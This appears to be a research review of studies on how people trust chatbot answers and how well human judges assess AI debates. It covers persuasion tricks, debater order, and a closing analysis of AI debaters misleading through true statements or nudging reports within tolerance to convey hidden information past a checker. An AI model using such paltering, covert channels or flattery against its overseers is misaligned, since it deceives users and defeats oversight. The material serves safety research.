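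Conversational style appears to affect people's trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they said was a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one question and received a false answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the error was blatant, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

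Every answer was false, however, so the friendlier chatbot may have raised trust in everything it said, right or wrong. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's errors when it was polite.

### What readers know

Readers who know a subject can still miss errors, though they should depend less on presentation. *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), a study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, recruited readers who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. The researchers separately varied how fluent the chatbot's text was and whether it contained errors. Readers missed most of the errors. The quiz can't show that they knew every detail the errors concerned, but the question about Moses suggests another explanation,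 which is that people often fail to compare what they read with what they know, especially when a false detail is close to the true one.

People who know too little to check an answer are in a worse position. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026, describes five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With wrong advice from an AI, they gave right answers a third as often and were more than twice as confident. Few people can recall such details, so it was sensible to accept advice, but because they had become more confident, they would have had no reason to look the answer up.

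The largest comparison of explanation styles also shows how much the reader's knowledge matters. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people rate their trust in a model's answers to test questions on a scale of 1 to 7. Each person saw ten right answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations written by Llama 3.3, an openly available model. For the wrong answers, the researchers varied the explanation's kind of reasoning, evidence, tone and format. For example, an explanation might cite a journal article or offer an equation, in a neutral, flattering or sympathetic tone.

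| Average trust (1 to 7) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

On easy questions, people trusted right answers much more than wrong ones. On hard questions, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. People were good at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, and bad at it in medicine and business, where the answer more often depends on facts the reader must already know. This explanation fits the pattern in law less well.

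Fan and colleagues emphasise that people trusted misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. But these averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. Someone who recognised an error from their own knowledge would normally have given that as the reason instead, so the comparison leaves out many of the people most likely to notice errors. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. The researchers also never asked participants whether they thought an answer was wrong, and a trust rating of 4.5, just above the middle of the scale, does not show whether they did.

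The study provides some evidence that citations and statistics make wrong answers more credible. Four of the ten combinations of features that most raised trust in wrong answers used citations or statistics, while none of the ten least trusted did. Fan and colleagues also conclude that a neutral tone is especially persuasive, but their ranking supports this less well, because neutral combinations made up six of the ten most trusted and six of the ten least trusted. With 126 possible combinations and about 6,000 ratings of wrong answers, each combination would have received about 50 ratings on average, so its exact position could easily be due to chance.

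The ten least trusted combinations all relied on equations or proofs. This might mean that people are good at spotting bad mathematics, or that an equation looks out of place in an answer about history. Citations are partly a matter of style, but a genuine one is also evidence that the reader can check. Readers may still trust an answer more because of a reference they haven't opened.

### Stating how uncertain the model is

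One remedy is to make the chatbot's wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations this way, for example by having the model say it was not sure when its confidence was low. People then estimated more realistically how likely the answers were to be right, and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement matters more, because hedging every answer equally could have produced the first.

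Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with stated probabilities. In one experiment, 100 students had to choose the shape that completed the pattern in each of ten visual puzzles. Those who had help from an AI saw its answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. Some also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, or the probability the AI gave to each option. Students earned money for each correct answer.

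When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Cohen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from this difference in the original version of the paper, from April 2026, but dropped it in the version they published in November, where the differences across conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The percentages correspond to 13 and 30 correct answers out of 80, which would fit 20 students per condition with four wrong AI answers each. That is a small sample, and answers from the same student aren't independent. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that probabilities work better than explanations.

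These figures are also not hit rates, since a student could reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong shape. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards, which isolates the explanation's effect. They looked at 206 cases in which a student had initially disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The explanations, half of which were heatmaps by design, evidently had little effect either way.

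Explanations helped more in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Students who read the model's explanations agreed most often with its right answers and also recovered most often from its wrong ones (47.5%). Greater general trust could explain the agreement but not the recovery, so these students seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on similar questions, but a researcher wrote their arguments, and a model's own reasoning may contain more visible mistakes. The result needs repeating. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery, which may be a slip, so the strength of the statistical support for the recovery result is unclear.

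The two tasks also show that an AI's probabilities are useful when they reveal its uncertainty. In the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which warned students that it was unsure. On the logic questions, the model often gave a very high probability to its answer even when it was wrong, so displaying that number would encourage readers to trust those errors. Hedged wording can also encourage trust in errors if the model doesn't use it selectively. When Fan and colleagues tested framings for wrong answers, the third most trusted combination was an admission of uncertainty, an equation and a neutral tone.

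Students may not have made full use of the probabilities they saw. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers they had already collected. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This produced the highest accuracy of all, but the rule still needs a test with new participants.

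### Warnings and source checks

Most chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes, which could lead people to doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing 419 people correct answers and answers with minor or major errors, with or without a warning of possible inaccuracies. The warning made people rate the erroneous answers as less accurate but did not significantly lower their ratings of correct ones. This suggests that a warning can help people tell wrong answers from correct ones, perhaps by prompting them to compare an answer with what they know. But the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust in the correct answers, and it asked people to judge accuracy, which makes them more alert to errors even without a warning.

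Liao and Sundar's results are less encouraging. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was either optional or required before continuing. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half did so when it was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so comparing them with the others probably overstates the button's effect.

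A good source check should work differently from a warning, since it gives one result for a supported claim and another for an unsupported one. The following invented figures show why this matters:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30% | 15% | 0.51 |
| Warning that only adds suspicion | 45% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Source check that half of readers use | 55% | 10% | 1.41 |

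The last row shows the result if readers who use the check reject 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the rest behave as they would without help. The warning leads readers to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and barely changes d′. The check leads them to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, even though half of them ignore it.

Checking an answer helps only if the source is reliable and the reader is willing to act on the result. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators asked several chatbots about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter. One answer was still among the best to the question even though evaluators noticed problems with its links, including one that didn't work. Another correctly said that there was no such charter but then presented material from other documents, and most evaluators found no flaws in it. As the tasks became denser,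 the evaluators relied more on surface features and missed well-formed errors. This fits the maze experiments, in which people checked less when checking took more effort.

Asking a chatbot to justify an answer is easier than opening its sources, but it may only produce more argument, which does not independently confirm the answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged AI output they thought was wrong. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery.

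Fan and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a check that would take less effort, in which software looks up every figure and citation in an explanation and marks each as verified or unverifiable. These labels could expose an invented journal article without the reader having to search for it, and they wouldn't cast doubt on genuine references. They would not expose fallacies or genuine references used to mislead.

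## Debate judges who hold wrong beliefs or face rhetorical tricks

Readers might notice more of a chatbot's errors if a second AI argued against its answers, but they would still have to decide which of the two to believe. In the experiments where debate worked best, such as the one by Khan and colleagues, judges read about science fiction stories they had no opinions on and could rely on verified quotations. People who ask about health or technology often already have opinions, some of them wrong. A debater may also try to win through style.

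### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that debate amplifies the judge's abilities and biases. Judges who can follow an argument, and who drop a mistaken belief when someone exposes it, could reach answers they would not have found alone. But a judge who welcomes any evidence for what they already believe would reward the debater who supplies it, and AI systems trained to win would learn to supply more. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. They didn't know which side of the threshold most people are on, and warned that this could differ between questions.

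Their call for experiments on people listed what a useful test needs. The judge shouldn't know the answer in advance, the false answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. For example, debating the result of a coin toss is pointless if only the debaters saw the coin land. The debaters must also be good at winning, because an honest debater who beats unskilled liars might still lose to skilled ones.

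In one of the researchers' own informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the lying expert. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. The researchers let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on divisive claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views and half who doubted the scientific consensus. The judges decided whether each claim was true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

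GPT-4o made the arguments and had relevant sources to cite. In a debate, two copies took opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. Judges answered before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each kind. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

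The small change with lone advisers conceals much larger effects in opposite directions:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

With the rows combined, judges ended up right about 84% of the time with a correct adviser and 37% of the time with a wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 71 of 140 sessions with a wrong adviser.

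In signal detection terms, the judges' hit rate of 37% and false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about 0.66, which is a strong lean towards accepting the advice. Their answers before the adviser wrote anything already correspond to a d′ of about 0.58, with a c close to zero. The conversation therefore made judges much more willing to accept the adviser's answer but barely improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The quiz takers who chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed much the same pattern.

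Judges may still have responded to the quality of the arguments. Correct advisers won over 75% of the judges who had started out against them, compared with 51% for wrong advisers. But in changing their minds so often, judges also threw away much of what they had known at the start, which cancelled most of the gain. (Another possibility is that judges whose first answer was right were surer of it, and so harder to move.)

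A d′ of 0.67 is well above the average of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lie detection, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. People who watch a stranger on video usually have no other information, whereas these judges had lived through the pandemic, and most of their d′ reflects what they already believed about the claims. They also spent about 11 minutes on each session, could ask questions, and judged a claim instead of a speaker's honesty.

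These judges' bias towards the adviser explains part of the ten-point difference in accuracy between them and judges in debates. With the same sensitivity (d′) but no bias, they would have been right about 63% of the time, three points more than they were. Most of the remaining seven points presumably came from hearing the case for both answers, though judges in debates were also nearly two points more accurate at the start.

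Debate's lead also depends on how often the lone adviser is wrong. At the rates above, judges would have been as accurate with an adviser that was right 70% of the time as they were with debate, and more accurate with a better adviser. This assumes that people would find its arguments just as persuasive as these. If so, debate helps most on questions that a chatbot often gets wrong, and could be worse than a single answer on easy ones.

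Conclusions about wrong beliefs are harder to draw from this experiment, because doubting the consensus evidently hadn't made the sceptical judges much less accurate on these claims. They judged 62.0% of the claims correctly before the debates and 69.0% afterwards, compared with 64.2% and 71.1% for the mainstream judges.

Sceptics and mainstream judges differed more when they had only one adviser. By the same calculation as before, sceptics rejected wrong advice 47% of the time and right advice 18% of the time, compared with 29% and 14% for mainstream judges. Perhaps people who doubt health authorities are also slower to believe a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). But with only 34 people in each group, the difference between these leads was not statistically significant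 (p = 0.13).

Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone adviser. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges' confidence ratings after consultancies were less informative than a constant 50%.

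### Unfamiliar technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten topics that many people are mistaken about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and photographs of black holes. Participants first said which of two general positions was true, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Roughly half chose the false one, and the researchers randomly dropped some responses to keep the two groups similar in size. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The experiments had 507 participants, who each took part once.

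Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and adviser, and had to keep its arguments consistent with the general position. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the truthful side explained that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which kept Concorde off profitable routes. The opposing side replied that such a ban was impossible because nobody had managed to build the aircraft.

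Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a lone adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence nevertheless rose more with the lone adviser, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

These starting points are ten points apart, which makes the groups harder to compare. The people who read debates began below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve, and their accuracy might have moved somewhat towards 50% if they had simply answered twice. Their final accuracy was 8.9 points higher than that of the people with a lone adviser, but the difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.25 in a standard test on the final answers). The debate group also earned more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy, which could have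 affected how carefully people read.

Two more groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% before any discussion. This is good evidence that reading a debate helped, and a fairer estimate of how much, because these people started close to 50%. Debate's lead over consultancy is now about ten points, the same as in the COVID-19 experiment, but it is still not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11), mainly because only 80 people had a lone adviser.

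People with a mistaken general belief improved more than the others, but most of them still chose the false specific statement after reading both sides. Among the same 324 people, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 28% to 44% for those who had chosen the false general position, and from 65% to 70% for those who had chosen the true one. The debates therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from 37 points to 26.

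An important weakness of the questions was that, on all ten topics, the true position was that science had advanced further than the false position claimed. A debate that left judges more impressed by technology in general would have raised their scores without making them better at judging arguments. The experiment included no topics on which the technology was a myth, so it couldn't measure how often judges came to believe in technology that didn't exist. The truthful side also had an easier task than it might on other topics, because its opponent sometimes had to explain away a famous aircraft.

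Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people to read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question. The 58.4% result was not significantly better than guessing, though the researchers suggest that the benefit carried over.

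The two experiments gave closely matching results on one point once people are split by whether they started with the right or wrong answer. The table uses the larger group of 324 for the debates about technology.

| | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19, lone adviser | 31% | 46% |
| Technology, debate | 16% | 35% |
| Technology, lone adviser | 44% | 41% |

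Lone advisers corrected about as many mistaken people as debates did, but they talked two to three times as many people out of a right answer. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer. A lone adviser argues against it half of the time, and nobody rebuts them, so people who start out right are more easily misled. People who start out wrong hear the case for the right answer only half of the time from a lone adviser, but they hear it without a rebuttal, which roughly makes up for hearing it less often.

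### Votes and discussion among judges

Irving and Askell had asked whether several judges together might do better than one. They pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

For p = 0.6 this is 0.648, and larger groups do better. But for p = 0.4 it is 0.352, so when people are usually wrong, their majority vote is wrong even more often than they are individually.

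Carro and colleagues tested this using the answers they had already collected. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer, once with equal votes and once with more weight given to confident people. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of the equal vote from 43.1% to 62.5%, and that of the weighted vote from 45.8% to 65.3%. The weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any procedure in the study, but it was right for only two more groups than the equal vote.

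The theorem predicts these results well. Individual readers were right 58.6% of the time after a debate, which implies about 63% for a majority of three. In the 36 groups where most members held the false general position, the majority was right 41.7% of the time, slightly less often than individuals with that belief (44%), as the theorem also predicts. In the other 36 groups, the majority was right 83.3% of the time. Adding judges therefore helps correct scattered errors but not a shared misconception, and in practice nobody may know whether a group shares one.

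The researchers formed the groups afterwards, so no group actually voted, and grouping the same people differently would have given somewhat different figures. Pooling had raised accuracy more in the study by Khan and colleagues, whose judges were more accurate individually and had each seen a different debate. When judges all read the same transcript, a weak argument by the truthful side can mislead all of them.

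Discussing the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. Small groups of people discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Other participants held a discussion with two AI models, each of which defended one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in both kinds of discussion finished far more confident than they had been before the debate.

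The AI judges in these studies are a poor substitute for human judges because they behaved differently. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, and it was right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

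### Anchors, fallacies, jargon and length

In those experiments, the debaters used whatever arguments they found. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University gave one side a rhetorical trick to use. For each of four short detective stories, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Judges did not see the story. The debaters had to keep to its facts but could interpret them as they liked.

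The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways. With anchoring, the debater kept returning to the facts from its opening speech so that they framed everything else. With fallacies, it repeatedly used one kind of bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options. The other two rewrites either added unnecessary legal or forensic jargon or made the text longer. The longer version also contained an extra supporting reason, so length was not the only change. Each trick appeared on the truthful side in some debates and on the false side in others, so the researchers could separate its influence from the strength of the case.

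Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. Only about 75 people saw each trick, which is too few to show which ones worked.

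The average also hides a lopsided pattern in the raw figures:

| | People | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side used a trick | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker used a trick | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker used a trick | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. But compared with the debates without tricks, a trick gained the second speaker about 21 points and the first speaker nothing. The first speaker may already have been so far ahead that a trick could add little, or the 72 people in the top row may by chance have favoured the first speaker unusually strongly. The study provides good evidence that the tricks changed some verdicts, but not that they would help whichever debater used them.

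The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers used it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore exaggerate the average effect of jargon or padding. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked, probably after far more attempts, so the selection makes the test more relevant to training.

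The judges' low overall accuracy is more discouraging than the effect of the tricks. Without tricks, they named the culprit about 51% of the time, no better than choosing at random between two suspects. Accuracy was about the same with tricks, because the tricks helped the truthful side as often as they hurt it. The figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a trick and 43% when its opponent did.

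Several features made these debates harder than the ones in which people did well. The researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story found most suspicious. Judges had no verified quotations, couldn't ask questions and saw only six speeches. Accuracy also varied widely by story. Among the people who explained their verdicts, it ranged from 72% for a story about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase.

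In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the thief had left the marks of her high heels in the bedroom carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 had focused on the colonel's chance to hide the necklace in his pockets. Pointing judges towards physical evidence might therefore help in some cases, but in the quarterback story, people who cited it did slightly worse than the others.

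### Noticing a trick

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. In debates with a trick, 55.2% reported some bias, compared with 48.6% in debates without one. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.17, which is lower than the average for detecting lies. About 30% of those who had read a debate with a trick correctly named the side that used it, and 11% also identified the trick. Length was the easiest trick to recognise, but only 21% identified it.

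People who correctly identified the side using the trick had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that recognising a trick may lead people to discount the argument. But people were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so rejecting an argument may instead have given them a reason to call it biased. The researchers asked afterwards to avoid putting people on their guard, but asking a separate group before the verdict could have settled which explanation was right.

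Noticing the trick didn't help people find the culprit either. Those who correctly named the side using it identified the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. This is expected when honest debaters use tricks as often as dishonest ones, because people who turn against a side for its jargon are then wrong half the time.

Experience did not clearly protect people from being misled. Those who said they knew the particular trick were just as likely as others to side with the debater who used it. People very familiar with detective stories named the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest, but this is one of many comparisons and could be a fluke. All of these measures of experience were self-reported, so a test of actual skill might give a different result.

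### Speaking order

Judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the debates without tricks (75% and 32%). The researchers regard this as a bias in favour of whoever speaks first, and say they balanced the order so it wouldn't distort their other results.

Balancing the speaking order across only four stories wasn't enough to establish this. Each story had a fixed order, and the truthful side went first in the quarterback and necklace stories, the two in which judges were most accurate. The results would look the same if the culprit was easier to recognise in those two stories. Running every story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

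A bias towards the first speaker would also be the opposite of what an earlier study found with an AI judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker when that speaker could see and answer the first speaker's latest argument. This makes sense because the second speaker gets an extra chance to reply, and nobody can answer its last speech. The second speaker in the detective debates also spoke last, yet people chose it less often. The difference might come from the judges, the questions or the stories.

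Researchers can avoid much of the problem by having both sides write each round at the same time and preparing every debate in two versions with the speakers swapped, as they did in the study of unfamiliar technologies. A chatbot user who asks for the case for and against an answer could do something similar by asking again with the order reversed. If the user's verdict changes, the arguments haven't settled the question.

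### Correct verdicts and misleading impressions

The debate experiments score judges on their verdicts, but a judge can reach the correct verdict and still form a false impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different selections of true statements, so it can choose the selection, framing and order that also serve some other aim.

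Suppose two AIs debate whether a medicine can cause liver damage, and it does so in one patient in 100,000. The debater arguing that it can could win by citing that figure or by describing three patients who nearly died. The judge reaches the correct verdict either way, but after hearing about the three patients, the judge may refuse a medicine they need. In that case, the debater on the correct side is paltering, or misleading the judge with true statements. Its opponent is arguing that the damage never happens, so it gains little by pointing out that the damage is rare.

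Holland and colleagues analysed a simplified, mathematical form of the problem. One AI works through a long calculation and reports a probability for each step, and a second AI can challenge any report. The judge upholds a challenge only if the report is wrong by more than a fixed tolerance. The first AI can therefore push every report slightly in the same direction without losing, and this pattern can carry information about something unrelated to the question. The information per step grows with the square of the push, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. An AI that halves the push to be safer therefore needs four times as many steps to convey the same information, which a long debate can easily provide.

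They propose that the second AI also look for small errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This would catch some of these patterns but give the judge more to check. It would be harder to apply to the debate about the medicine, where each patient's story is true and there are no errors to add up.

The analysis measures how much information a transcript contains and involved no human participants, so it doesn't estimate how often a judge would be misled in this way. Experimenters could measure this by asking judges further questions after a correct verdict, such as how common the liver damage is. The experiment in which people read about one question and then answered another on the same topic had a similar design, but its debaters aimed only to win.
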